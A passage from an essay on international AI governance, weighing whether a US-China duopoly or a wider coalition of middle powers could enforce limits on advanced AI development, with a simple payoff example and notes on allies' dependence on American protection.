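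The duopoly charge covers two arrangements. If the United States and China kept building advanced AI while forbidding it to others, they would share the position of a hegemon, and countries like Brazil or Kenya would be little better off than under one hegemon. If both obeyed the limit they enforced, other states would still have had little say in writing it, but they would be subject to the same rule as the enforcers. The MIRI draft is meant to create this second arrangement. But it gives each country a veto over decisions, so other members could not hold the two to the limit if both decided to relax it.

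More enforcers would make that kind of deal harder. Suppose a racing United States would lose 1.5 if China retaliated and another 1 if the countries that supply its chip industry cut it off. Neither penalty outweighs the gain of 2 from racing alone, but together they add up to 2.5. The suppliers could threaten China in the same way, as long as it still needed foreign machines, parts or maintenance. A middle power could also host the chips that Patell and Guest propose the United States place outside its control, and hold a similar deposit from China.

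A larger group also has more ways to fail. Members may disagree about whether someone has broken the limit, and each may hope that another will take on the burden of punishing the violator. Washington and Beijing may not want the help either, because giving middle powers a say in enforcement would take some control away from both, and neither needs their permission to keep racing.

The middle powers with the most leverage over AI also have a lot to lose by using it against the United States. South Korea, which supplies memory, and the Netherlands, which supplies lithography machines, both depend on American protection. The Dutch government has refused to let Washington dictate its export rules, but threatening to cut off American companies would be a much bigger step. Few American allies could take it without first considering who would defend them.
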